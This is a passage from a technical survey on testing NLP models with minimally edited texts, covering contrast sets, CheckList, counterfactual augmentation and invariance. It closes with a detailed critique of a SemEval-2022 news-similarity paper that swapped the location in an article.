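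The table shows percent accuracy on original and revised reviews. Guessing would score 50%. The linear model uses only the words in a review, not their order.

| Training reviews | Linear model, original | Linear model, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| both together (3,400) | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
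| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

The linear model had learned to rely on words that happen to go with good or bad reviews, such as "romantic" and "horror". Workers left these words alone when they reversed a review's opinion, so in the combined data each word appears about equally often with both labels and no longer predicts either. Adding the edited reviews thus removes a shortcut without anyone having to identify it first. BERT's accuracy fell much less on the revised reviews, perhaps because its pretraining had included many texts in which the shortcuts didn't hold.

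The revised premises are an especially clear test of models given only the hypothesis. One such model labelled 69% of the original SNLI pairs correctly. Changing only the premise can't change its answer, so if it is right about the original pair, it is wrong about both revised versions, and if it is wrong about the original, it is right about exactly one of them. Its expected accuracy on the revised premises is therefore (100 − 69) / 2, or 15.5%, and its measured accuracy was 15.4%.

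### Contrast sets: experts edit the test items

In *Annotation Artifacts* and similar work, researchers had shown that a test set often has the same gaps as its training set. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed filling these gaps around individual test items. An expert takes an item x and writes a few close variants, most of which have a different right answer. Formally, a contrast set is a sample from

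{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

where y′ is the right answer for variant x′, d is a distance between texts and ε is a small limit. In practice there is no formula for d, and the experts judge what counts as a small change.

The team recommends that the people who made a dataset also write its contrast sets, because they know what it is meant to test. It also recommends that they not check how a model responds to each edit, because the set would then reflect that model's weaknesses. Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 of them took 17 to 50 hours.

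The main measure is contrast consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets the original and every variant right. It is stricter than accuracy. If a task has two labels and each edit reverses the label, a model that ignores the edits can still be 50% accurate, but its consistency will be 0.

The table gives results for six of the ten datasets, each from a strong model of the time. The scores are percentages, but the measure of correctness varies by task.

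| Task | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM: does a statement support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ: yes/no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP: questions that need counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| NLVR2: is a sentence true of two pictures? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
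| English parsing: what does a phrase modify? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The rows are not directly comparable because BoolQ has nearly five edits per set and PERSPECTRUM has one, so a model has more chances to fail a BoolQ set. Difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the models' lower scores on the edited items, since people's scores fell less. On the four datasets where the researchers tested themselves, their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, compared with 4.6 to 15.2 for the models.

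The parsing result shows how an edit can reveal a shortcut that ordinary scores miss. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" describes the talks. Replacing it with "with great urgency" means the phrase now describes the demanding. The parser almost never changed its analysis after such edits, and its output seemed to depend only on the words "demanded", "talks" and "with".

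Gardner and colleagues stress that contrast sets have "only negative predictive power". They can prove that a model's decision boundary is wrong but not that it is right, because nobody can write every possible variant. A model that responds correctly to "Porto" may still ignore the name of a village it has never encountered.

Automatic edits are difficult because a program that reliably alters a text so that the correct answer changes usually has to be able to do the task already. Place names are a partial exception, since replacing one town with another usually changes where an event happened, whatever the rest of the text is about.

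### CheckList: changing a name in one question or in both

Ribeiro and colleagues built a system called CheckList, which combines the invariance and directional tests described earlier with minimum functionality tests, which are simple new examples with known answers. The user draws up a grid with abilities, such as handling negation, names or word order, in the rows and the three kinds of test in the columns, then fills in as many cells as possible. Templates can produce hundreds of examples at once. For instance, "I didn't love the food" becomes a pattern with slots for the negation, the verb and the noun.

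In one test, replacing one place name with another in tweets addressed to airlines changed the predicted sentiment in 7.0% of cases for Microsoft's commercial model, 14.8% for Amazon's and 20.8% for Google's. A case counted as a failure only if the label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1, which excludes trivial changes near the boundary between labels.

The tests on Quora question pairs are closer to similarity scoring. The table gives failure rates, in percent, for base-size versions of BERT and RoBERTa, both trained to detect duplicate questions.

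| Kind of test | Change or pair | Right response | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance | "Hillary Clinton" becomes "Nicole Perez" in both questions | same judgement as before | 11.8 | 9.4 |
| Directional | "Donald Trump" becomes "John Green" in one question | not duplicates | 35.1 | 30.1 |
| Directional | the names and first word stay, and a language model rewrites the rest | not duplicates | 30.0 | 32.8 |
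| Invariance | synonyms replace some words | same judgement as before | 13.1 | 12.7 |
| Invariance | two neighbouring letters change places | same judgement as before | 18.2 | 12.0 |
| Directional | one question becomes a paraphrase of the other | duplicates | 69.0 | 25.0 |
| Invariance | the two questions change places | same judgement as before | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Minimum functionality | eating "before 10pm" and eating "after 10pm" | not duplicates | 98.0 | 34.4 |
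| Minimum functionality | "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" | duplicates | 65.8 | 98.6 |
| Minimum functionality | "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?" | not duplicates | 97.4 | 100.0 |

BERT and RoBERTa had almost the same accuracy on ordinary Quora pairs, 91.1% and 91.3%, but failed some of these tests at very different rates. BERT treated nearly all the "before" and "after" pairs as duplicates, while RoBERTa did so for about a third.

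The first two rows are the closest precedents for swapping a place name in a pair of news reports. Replacing a person's name in both questions leaves their relationship intact, so a model that changes its judgement must be reacting to who the person is. Replacing it in only one makes them different questions, yet both models still called about a third of these pairs duplicates. In the third row, the names match but little else does, and the models again called about a third of the pairs duplicates. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the models match names too readily without understanding how a name affects the meaning. Word overlap could also explain the second row more simply, since questions that differ in one name still share most of their words.

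A word-counting model could pass the first two tests, since only the change to one question lowers the overlap much. The synonym test helps expose such a model because it also changes words in the pair, but the model's output should not change. This test is an early, rough version of the control edits that researchers later matched more carefully to the edit being studied.

A yes-or-no judgement also hides how much the model's output changed. If a name swap lowers the probability of "duplicate" from 0.95 to 0.60, the model fails the directional test, just as it would if the probability hadn't changed. A similarity score avoids this problem if the researcher reports the size of the change.

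CheckList was useful to people who already tested their models carefully. The Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment model spent about five hours using CheckList and found many bugs they hadn't known about. In a separate study, 18 language researchers and engineers had two hours to test the BERT duplicate detector. Those without help found an average of 2.2 bugs they considered worth investigating, those with the list of abilities found 5.5, and those who also had templates found 6.2.

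### Replacing one text with a random one

The most drastic edit replaces an entire text. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) starts with pairs for which a model predicted a relationship, such as entailment or paraphrase. It keeps one text and replaces the other with a text from a random pair in the same dataset, five times for each pair. Two random texts almost never have the predicted relationship, so the model should now predict "neutral" or "not a paraphrase". The model's attentiveness is the share of predictions that change in this way.

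This test needs no editors and very few of its edits are invalid. When the researchers checked 50 random pairings from each of their inference and paraphrase datasets, the expected label was right every time.

Models trained on the small inference dataset RTE changed nearly all their predictions, but most of those trained on MultiNLI changed between 64% and 82%. In the remaining cases, they still predicted entailment or contradiction for unrelated sentences, presumably because of cues in the hypothesis. So a cue in the data sometimes leads a model to ignore half its input, but not always. Adding random pairings labelled "neutral" to the training data raised one model's attentiveness on MultiNLI from 71.5% to 99.7% without changing its ordinary accuracy of 89.3%.

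A random partner usually differs in topic, place, date and wording. A model that relies only on topic would pass easily, so the test can't show which content a similarity score depends on. Random pairs can still provide a reference point when a model's scores fall in a narrow range. If random pairs average 0.70 and matching pairs average 0.80, a drop of 0.05 after a place swap is half the gap between those averages.

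### A formal definition of invariance

These tests share an idea that Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, put into mathematical form. Let Z be a feature that shouldn't affect the prediction, and let X(z) be the text that would have existed if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

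f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

apart from cases with zero probability. In words, changing the irrelevant feature never changes the model's output for any individual text. For instance, a model that predicts a film's star rating from a review should give the same answer whether the review mentions Adam Sandler, a comedy actor, or Hugh Grant, a romance actor.

For a similarity score s(a, b), the requirement becomes s(a, b(z)) = s(a, b(z′)), where z and z′ are two values of a feature that shouldn't matter, such as wording. For the intended feature, the score should be higher when a and b have the same value than when they have different values.

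The definition also implies that a simple word swap is incomplete. If a flood had happened in Porto instead of Lyon, the report would probably have mentioned a different river, mayor and fire service too. Replacing only the town's name only approximates that report, and the result may be text that no journalist would have written.

Nobody can observe the same text with two values of Z, except by editing it. Veitch and colleagues therefore looked for signs of invariance in ordinary data. What to look for depends on how the data arose:

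- If the text causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review was helpful, and a hidden common cause links Z to the label, the prediction of an invariant model must be statistically independent of Z.
- If the label causes the text, as when a reviewer has an opinion of a film and then writes about it, the prediction must be independent of Z among texts with the same label.

Both conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Suppose changing Z turns half the low predictions high and an equal number of high predictions low. The overall distribution stays the same, so the model meets the condition even though its output changes for many individual texts. Testing actual edits reveals these changes.

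The team trained BERT with a penalty for violating one of the two conditions, then tested it on edited product reviews. In an artificial case, they tied Z to altered spellings of "the" and "a". With the penalty that matched the origin of the data, the share of predictions changed by the edits fell to 1.4%. The best result with the other penalty was 2.8%, and it lowered accuracy. In a more natural case, they swapped positive and negative adjectives, and the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to the edits than training without a penalty did.

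Invariance can also remove useful information. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which is more helpful to readers. A model that is completely invariant to enthusiasm must also ignore the added detail.

### When an edit doesn't do what it should

All these methods depend on the edit having the intended effect. Chiang and Lee (2022) checked this in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* for programs that replace words with supposed synonyms to make a classifier fail. One such program takes its synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, but ignores which sense of a word the sentence uses. In "I highly recommend it", the program could replace "recommend" with "urge", which WordNet lists as a synonym for another sense of the word. That would change the meaning, whereas "commend" would preserve it.

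When this program replaced 26,600 words in news texts, only about 20% of the replacements matched the original sense, and 75% matched a different sense. Programs that choose replacements with a language model did worse. BERT suggested 30 candidates for each hidden word, and on average only 0.08 of them were synonyms in the right sense. These figures are approximate because they depend on WordNet and on software that estimates the sense of each word, but that imprecision can't explain such a large gap.

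Developers usually try to remove bad replacements with a filter. They embed the original and the edited sentence and reject the edit if the cosine similarity falls below a threshold, often around 0.85. Chiang and Lee tested this filter by replacing between one and ten words in each text with synonyms that fit the word's meaning in context, synonyms for a different meaning of the word, antonyms or random words. They measured the similarity of the edited texts to the originals with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a widely used embedding model.

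Replacing more words lowered the similarity score, but by nearly the same amount whether the replacements were antonyms or true synonyms. The score stayed above roughly 0.80 even when the replacements were random common words. Scores for valid and invalid replacements overlapped so heavily that no threshold could separate them, and other sentence encoders behaved similarly.

Using a similarity model to vet the edits for testing a similarity model is therefore circular. Suppose a researcher wants control edits that preserve the meaning and keeps only those with a high cosine similarity to the original. If the filter can't detect antonyms, some controls will reverse the meaning, and a good model will look unstable when it correctly lowers its score. If the filter is closely related to the model under test, the researcher will select edits that barely change that model's score, and any other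 drop will look large by comparison. A better encoder would let through fewer bad edits but wouldn't remove this second problem.

Other automatic checks don't reliably identify plausible edits either. *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification* (Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem, 2025) tested three programs that rewrite sentences from the US central bank to change how a classifier labels them. The programs succeeded in 34%, 51% and 74% of cases. Central bank employees rated the plausibility of a small sample, and the highest-rated program averaged 2.45 out of 5. The program with the 74% success rate wrote fluent sentences but misused technical terms. Neither embedding distance nor any other automatic measure in the study correlated reliably with the plausibility ratings, though the sample was too small to detect any but a strong correlation.

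People still have to check at least a sample of the edits, as they did for PAWS and the revised SNLI pairs, to confirm that the intended feature changed and that nothing else relevant did.

### Training on edited texts

Adding edited texts to the training data might remove the shortcuts that the edits expose, and the first results were encouraging. Kaushik and colleagues trained five kinds of sentiment model on film reviews and tested them on Amazon reviews, Twitter posts and Yelp reviews. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, models trained on a mixture of original and revised reviews did better than models trained on the same number of original ones. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp.

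A follow-up, *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020), added noise to the words that justify each review's label. If models generalise by using those words, the noise should lower their accuracy on other kinds of text. A linear model's accuracy on Yelp fell from 79.9% to 75.9% as the noise rose from 0% to 100%, but BERT's accuracy on Amazon rose from 76.2% to 79.3%, so the explanation fits the linear model better than BERT.

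The benefit didn't carry over to inference. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa on each of three sets: 1,700 original SNLI pairs, those pairs plus their revisions (8,300 in total), and 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. They tested each version on MultiNLI, which covers more kinds of text. Adding the revisions to the original pairs helped, but no more than adding ordinary pairs did.

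One likely reason is that edited copies repeat most of the original wording. The set with revisions contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, while the ordinary set of the same size had 60,200. When the researchers added the harmless phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, the model trained on revisions also did worse than the one trained on the 1,700 original pairs alone. The edits had probably strengthened the link between negation and contradiction.

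Joshi and He (2021) offer an explanation, with an example, in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. The premise describes a woman whose two children are eating a pizza. An editor makes the true hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" false by changing "eating" to "drinking". Every other word now appears with both labels, so a word-based model trained on this pair learns to use only the verb. It will then misclassify a hypothesis made false by changing "two" to "three".

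The same mechanism stopped "horror" from predicting bad film reviews. Training on edits reduces the weight a model gives to whatever the editors leave unchanged, whether that is a shortcut or something the model needs.

They worked this out exactly for a linear model with both intended and shortcut features. If the edits change all the intended features, the model learns to ignore the shortcut. If they change only some, the untouched ones look just like shortcuts. Write μᵣ for the average values of all the intended features in one class, scaled so that ‖μᵣ‖ = 1, and μᵣ₁ for the part that the editors change. With the shortcut equally strong, training on edits gives a larger error than training without them whenever

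‖μᵣ₁‖² < (1 + √13) / 6 ≈ 0.77

So the edits have to cover roughly three-quarters of the intended signal, measured in this way, before they can be relied on to help.

To see whether real models behave similarly, Joshi and He sorted the revised SNLI pairs by the kind of edit. They trained RoBERTa on 1,400 examples at a time, half originals and half versions with one kind of edit, and compared each resulting model with one trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

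| Training data | Tested on replaced words | Tested on insertions | Tested on changed numbers | Tested on negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Training on replaced words or insertions improved results on the same kind of edit and worsened them on the others. Some of these differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, which reached about five points, but training on insertions lowered results on negation by 14 points. Training on replaced phrases transferred better, probably because that category covers many kinds of change. Including more kinds of edit in the same amount of data raised accuracy on MultiNLI. Word overlap was more strongly associated with entailment in the revised SNLI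 pairs than in the original data, so the edits had strengthened one of the best-known shortcuts.

By the same reasoning, a similarity model trained only on pairs with swapped towns might learn to compare towns and give less weight to dates.

Later researchers tried to make the edits more varied. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, used a language model to make larger, looser changes to film reviews, and in some settings these worked better as training data than people's minimal edits. *CREST* (2023) reports that adding generated edits equal to 4% of the film-review dataset improved accuracy on every outside test set and helped more than human edits did, but at 85%, accuracy on those test sets began to fall.

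Edits are still useful as tests despite the weak training results. Training on a narrow set of edits may teach the model to ignore everything outside that set, but in a test, a change in the score is easier to interpret when only one thing in the text has changed. Huang and colleagues still recommend adding edited examples to test sets.

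## 2022: changing the location in a news article

CheckList swapped place names in tweets and short questions. Goel and Reddy (2022), in *Wolfies at SemEval-2022 Task 8*, made the same kind of edit to a full news article. They were building a model to score how similar two articles are in location, and when they changed the location in one article, the score stayed high. They concluded that the model wasn't using the location properly. The paper, which began as a university course project, describes the test in two sentences and leaves out most of what a reader would need to check that conclusion. But their data give good reasons to think that a model could learn to score location similarity without using the location properly.

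### Seven ratings for every pair of articles

SemEval is the series of language-processing competitions that included the 2017 similarity task. In its 2022 Task 8, teams had to predict how closely two news articles cover the same story. The organisers began with about 60 million articles in ten languages, all from the first half of 2020, and ended with 4,918 pairs for training and 4,902 for testing (Chen, Zeynali and colleagues, 2022, *SemEval-2022 Task 8*). In some pairs, the two articles were in different languages, such as German and English.

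Twenty-five paid annotators compared the articles. Each first labelled 30 practice pairs and 30 calibration pairs, and discussed disagreements until the group settled them. For each pair in the dataset, they then answered seven questions on a four-point scale from 1 ("very similar") to 4 ("very dissimilar"). The table shows how well they agreed.

| Rating | What the annotators compared | Krippendorff's α | Gwet's AC1 |
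|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | places, cities and countries in focus | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Entities | people, companies, products and other names, excluding places | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Time | the periods the articles describe or are relevant to | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Narrative | the pattern of the story | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Overall | whether both cover the same news story, leaving aside style, framing and tone | 0.77 | 0.76 |
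| Style | the way of writing | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Tone | the mood | 0.38 | 0.67 |

Both measures equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Krippendorff's α can be low when most answers are the same, because chance agreement is then high. This affects time, style and tone, where the annotators mostly chose "very similar". Gwet's AC1 is less sensitive to such uneven answers. Geography scores well on both measures, so people can judge it fairly consistently.

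The organisers ranked the teams only on the overall rating, by the Pearson correlation between each system's scores and the average human rating. The best system reached 0.818. The best annotator's ratings correlated at 0.88 with the average of the other annotators' ratings, but on a different set of pairs.

### Moving one article to a random place

Goel and Reddy (team Wolfies) built on MiniLM, a small pretrained bi-encoder. They trained a separate network for each of the seven ratings, so one network predicted only the geography rating.

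At first they gave the geography model the full text of both articles. It did worse on test data than a later version, and they suspected that it was responding to the text as a whole instead of the places in it. To check, they picked two articles that the model scored as highly similar in location, changed the location in one by hand to "some random place", and scored the pair again. The model still rated them as quite similar.

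The score should have fallen, because it was meant to measure only location. If the edit changed every mention of the place, a high score afterwards is an error, and similarity of topic is an obvious possible cause.

### Giving the model only the place names

Their remedy was to remove everything else from the input:

1. A language-analysis program called Stanza finds the place names in each article.
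2. The embedding model turns each place name into an embedding, and the average of these represents the article.
3. The system compares the two averages, either by cosine or with a small trained network.

They did the same with dates and times for the time rating, and with all names for the entity rating. The other four ratings still used the full text. The geography and time ratings also used the full text when Stanza found no place or date in an article.

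To measure the error, they converted the human ratings to a scale from 0 (very dissimilar) to 1 (very similar) and averaged the squared differences between score and rating. The table gives these errors for the English MiniLM model, where lower is better.

| Rating | Input | Error with cosine | Error with trained network | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | places only | 0.150 | 0.135 | 10% |
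| Time | dates and times only | 0.132 | 0.074 | 44% |
| Entities | names only | 0.288 | 0.106 | 63% |
| Narrative | full text | 0.129 | 0.119 | 8% |
| Style | full text | 0.192 | 0.075 | 61% |
| Tone | full text | 0.187 | 0.077 | 59% |
| Overall | full text | 0.131 | 0.122 | 7% |

These figures can't show whether the remedy worked, because both geography figures come from the version that uses only place names. The difference between them is the effect of adding a trained network. Goel and Reddy say that the full text did worse on test data, but they give no error for it. They also don't report repeating the swap on the repaired system.

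The geography network has the highest error of the seven trained networks, 0.135, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 1.1 points on the original four-point scale (√0.135 × 3). If the annotators had used all four options equally often, a system that answered 0.5 every time would have had an error of 0.139, which is hardly worse. Goel and Reddy suggest that general-purpose embedding models place all location names close together, which makes it hard for a network to tell them apart. That is plausible, but they didn't measure the distances.

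Comparing rows is also risky. The three lowest errors in the network column are for time, style and tone, where most annotators chose "very similar". A network can get a low error on these by always giving a high score. Some of the improvement over cosine may also come from learning where the ratings usually lie, rather than from distinguishing the pairs better.

When Stanza finds place names in both articles, the location score can't depend on floods or strikes, because the network has no access to them. Extraction therefore blocks the topic shortcut without the model having to learn to avoid it. But the average gives every place the same weight. If a report on a flood in Lyon quotes a minister in Paris and compares the damage with an earlier flood in Porto, Paris and Porto count as much as Lyon. The entity rating had a similar problem. Each article had more than 20 names, and Goel and Reddy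 blame the very high cosine error of 0.288 on averaging them.

### Why the story gives away the place

Two randomly chosen articles are rarely related, so the organisers looked for pairs that might be. They tried comparing embeddings of headlines and opening paragraphs, but Chen, Samory and colleagues (2024) report in *A Multilingual Similarity Dataset for News Article Frame*, a later account of the same project, that shared named entities worked better. In the first version, a program extracted the names of people, places and organisations from each article and selected pairs whose lists had high Jaccard similarity. Later versions also required the two articles to have appeared within a few days of each other. Once the first labels were available, a simple classifier helped to choose more pairs, using the number of shared words, the number of shared names and the gap between publication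 dates.

This procedure made the dataset affordable, but it also linked the features that a swap test tries to separate. Two articles that share many names and have nearly the same date are often about the same events, and reports of the same events nearly always have the same location. A model trained to predict the geography rating can therefore do fairly well by estimating whether the articles are about the same events.

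To learn that place matters in its own right, the model would need pairs of articles that tell much the same story about different places, like the pair Goel and Reddy's edit produced. The early months of the COVID-19 pandemic must have produced thousands of such pairs, such as reports of the first death in each of two regions. Selecting pairs for shared names would have made them rarer in the dataset, because the reports would name different places, officials and hospitals.

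Pairs of articles that share a place but tell different stories are easier to find. The table shows four pairs from the project. The first comes from the competition paper and the next two from the 2024 extension. The last comes from the training data, as printed in *HFL at SemEval-2022 Task 8* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2022).

| Articles | Geography | Time | Narrative | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
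| Two reports that New York City is testing two more people for coronavirus | very similar | very similar | very similar | very similar |
| Virginia's first coronavirus death (March 2020) and new cases there (April 2020) | very similar | somewhat dissimilar | somewhat similar | somewhat similar |
| A South African company head backs the lockdown and a church leader there defies it | very similar | somewhat dissimilar | somewhat dissimilar | somewhat dissimilar |
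| A lawsuit over the police clearing protesters near the White House and a Joe Biden speech criticising the same action | very similar | very similar | somewhat similar | very dissimilar |

Geography is rated "very similar" in all four rows, but the overall ratings cover every value on the scale, so a matching location does little to predict the overall rating.

The ratings for the whole dataset are consistent with this. The overall rating correlates most strongly with narrative (0.88) and entities (0.79). Squaring 0.88 gives 0.77, so a straight-line prediction from narrative alone would account for about 77% of the variation in the overall rating. A system that captured the narrative and ignored the location could still do very well in the competition.

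Singh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *GateNLP-UShef at SemEval-2022 Task 8*, measured how much the names contribute. Their system, which came second, combined a bi-encoder with four cosine similarities between the two articles' lists, one each for places, dates, quantities and other names. The table gives correlations with the overall rating on the test pairs.

| What the system compares | Correlation |
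|---|---|
| Places only | 0.267 |
| Quantities only | 0.358 |
| Dates only | 0.435 |
| Organisations, people and other names only | 0.455 |
| Embeddings of the articles (LaBSE model) | 0.7919 |
| The same, with extra training data | 0.8009 |
| The same, with all four lists added | 0.8016 |

The figure for places probably understates how much location matters to people. The feature counts only exact matches, so it treats "NYC" and "New York City" as different places. The organisers also chose the pairs partly because their names overlapped, and a feature that is high for most pairs can't do much to rank them.

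Adding all four lists to the best model raised its correlation by less than 0.001. The gain was statistically significant, as even tiny gains can be with almost 5,000 test pairs. The largest gain among the four embedding models tested this way was 0.0027. Perhaps the embeddings already contained the useful information about names, or names add little once a system has compared the stories. Both explanations fit these correlations, but they predict different results for a swap. If the embedding already reflects the place, changing the place should lower the score.

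*CrossNews-UA* (Dementieva, Sukhodolskaya and Fraser, 2025) again rated location separately. For each of its 500 article pairs, three crowdworkers compared the "who", "what", "where" and "when", so researchers can grade a model on "where" alone. But Task 8 also had a separate rating for geography, and a full-text model still used other cues to predict it. The pairs in *CrossNews-UA* also tend to share a topic, because it collected Ukrainian articles by searching for keywords taken from Task 8 articles.

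### Pairs that misled the leading systems

The winning system, from Xu and colleagues' HFL team, scored 0.818. It was a cross-encoder based on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual version of RoBERTa. The team trained it on all seven ratings at once, giving most of the weight to the overall rating. In their cross-validation tests, this gave a correlation of 85.33 (out of 100), compared with 84.94 when they trained on the overall rating alone.

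Training on the geography rating may make a model rely more on places. But if the same general resemblance predicts both ratings, the model can use that resemblance for both instead. Xu and colleagues report no edits that would show which happened.

Their experiments with shortened articles show that a news report contains many overlapping cues. XLM-RoBERTa can process only 512 tokens (words or word fragments) at a time, which leaves about 256 for each article. Using the first 256 tokens gave a correlation of 84.94. Using the last 256 still gave 78.85, even though the end of an article usually contains the least important details. The best combination, the first 200 and the last 56, gave 85.38. Changing a single place name would leave nearly all of the overlapping cues intact.

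Xu and colleagues also tried embedding the two articles separately and report a large drop in performance. But Singh and colleagues' bi-encoder scored only 0.017 below the winner, so a bi-encoder can come close to a cross-encoder on this task.

The leading systems all had difficulty with pairs of articles that share places, entities and times but tell different stories. Chen and colleagues analysed the errors of the 21 teams that scored at least 0.70. Among pairs rated at least somewhat similar in geography, entities, time and narrative, the systems' average error was larger when annotators had judged the stories more dissimilar overall, with a correlation of 0.88. The lawsuit and the Biden speech are one such pair. These pairs can't be very common, because narrative and overall ratings agree closely, so a system can handle them badly and still achieve a high correlation.

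Singh and colleagues examined their own system's worst mistakes, 46 pairs for which its score was more than two points from the human rating. In 31 of them, it had rated dissimilar articles as similar. In one such pair, both articles were about COVID-19 in Azerbaijan, but one covered quarantine policy and the other sanitary rules. The annotators had judged them dissimilar, but the system gave them 1.77 on a scale where 1 is most similar. Adding the lists of names reduced the error for 22 of the 31 pairs. The lists may therefore help where shared topics mislead the embedding, but Singh and colleagues don't say how large the reductions were.

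The other 15 mistakes were similar articles rated as dissimilar, all because the program that downloaded the articles had failed to get their real content. On one Arabic news site, it saved the site's banner in place of every article. When the team left out the 25 test pairs that involved this site, the system's correlation on Arabic pairs rose from 0.694 to 0.841. The same problem could affect a swap test on downloaded news, which is a reason to check the text that goes into the model.

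These natural errors involve different stories set in the same place, while Goel and Reddy's edited pair has the same story set in different places. A model that relies on general resemblance would score both kinds of pair too high. Only the first kind appears often enough in the competition data for the organisers to study, so researchers who want to test the second mostly have to create it.

Task 8 is still difficult for current models. Researchers now use MTEB's *STS22.v2*, a version that leaves out pairs with an empty text. On this version, El Assadi and colleagues report Spearman correlations of 73.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 69.5 for the embedding model with the best average. Both models score above 82 on each of the other nine similarity datasets in the comparison. These figures aren't directly comparable with the competition's 0.818, which is a Pearson correlation for a system trained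 on Task 8 pairs. With such training, bi-encoders can now match the 2022 winner. *Hierarchical Level-Wise News Article Clustering via Multilingual Matryoshka Embeddings* (Hanley and Durumeric, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.816 for a bi-encoder whose training data included articles with replaced names.

### What the single swap can support

Goel and Reddy edited one pair. A single failure shows that a model doesn't always respond to location as it should, but gives very little indication of how often it fails. If the model failed on only 5% of such edits, it would still have a 5% chance of failing on one randomly chosen pair, which is low but not low enough to rule out. The result is therefore compatible with any failure rate from 5% to 100%.

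They don't give the score before or after the edit. One step in the human rating, such as from "very similar" to "somewhat similar", is 0.33 on their scale. A drop from 0.95 to 0.93 would mean the model hardly responded, while a drop from 0.95 to 0.70 would be a sizeable response, though still too small. A researcher might describe the articles as "quite similar" in either case.

The edit may also change the location less than intended. If an article mentions Lyon six times and the edit changes only the headline, five mentions remain, and a fairly high location score is reasonable. Even if the edit replaces every "Lyon", other details such as the river may still point to the original place. The annotators' question covered both cities and countries, so they might still call the geography somewhat similar if an event moved from Lyon to Marseille.

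Some of the changed words may never have reached the model. Goel and Reddy say that MiniLM cuts off its input after 256 words, while their articles had up to 1,000. According to Hugging Face's *all MiniLM L6 v2*, the limit for the model they probably used is actually 256 word pieces, which is usually fewer than 256 words because long or unusual words are split into several pieces. If every changed mention came after the cut-off, the edit did not alter the model's input, so the score could not have changed. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because news reports usually give the location near the beginning, and Goel and Reddy had removed very common words such as "the", which lets more of each article fit. But they don't say where the changed words were.

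It also does not identify the model that they tested. The swap appears in the description of the baseline, which compares embeddings by cosine. But the same passage describes the full-text version as "less overfitted", which suggests a trained network. Overfitting means learning details of the training data that don't carry over to new data, and computing a cosine between two fixed embeddings involves no learning.

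The description of the trained network can't be entirely right either. Goel and Reddy say that its last layer has a single output, which passes through a function called softmax to give a score between 0 and 1. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

softmax(zᵢ) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

With only one number in the list, this is exp(z₁) / exp(z₁), which is always 1. A network built this way would give every pair the highest possible similarity, and no edit could change the score.

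The published errors rule this out. The average overall rating in the dataset is 2.62, or 0.46 on the converted scale, so a system that always answered 1 would have an error of at least (1 − 0.46)², or about 0.29. The reported error is 0.122. They presumably used another function, such as the sigmoid, which converts a single number to a value between 0 and 1. The mistake may be only in the write-up, but it makes the experiment harder to reproduce. Their inconsistent description of the larger embedding model does too. They introduce it as a way around the 256-word limit but later say that its input also stopped at 256 words.

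The final system's poor performance weakens the conclusion further. On the official test pairs, the chosen version, which used a multilingual MiniLM, had a correlation of only 0.288 with the overall rating, while every team in the official ranking had a best score of at least 0.350. A model whose scores match human ratings this poorly may respond weakly to everything that matters, including the story, the people and the date. Its failure to respond to location would then be no evidence that it relied on topic instead.

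Goel and Reddy blame the low correlation mainly on languages, saying that neither Stanza nor the multilingual model supported Polish and Turkish. This explanation is weak. Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models*, the documentation for the embedding model, lists Polish and Turkish among its training languages, along with the other eight in the competition. Stanza shouldn't have affected the overall score, which used the full text without extraction. Only 609 of the 4,902 test pairs, about 12%, include an article in Polish or Turkish. The cause of the low correlation remains unknown. The swap may also have involved the English model, for which Goel and Reddy report no correlation.

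Their suspicion about the full-text model may well have been right, since the dataset makes the shortcut easy to learn. But most of the evidence for it comes from how Chen and colleagues built the dataset, and very little comes from the swap.

### How far a few words can move the score of a long text

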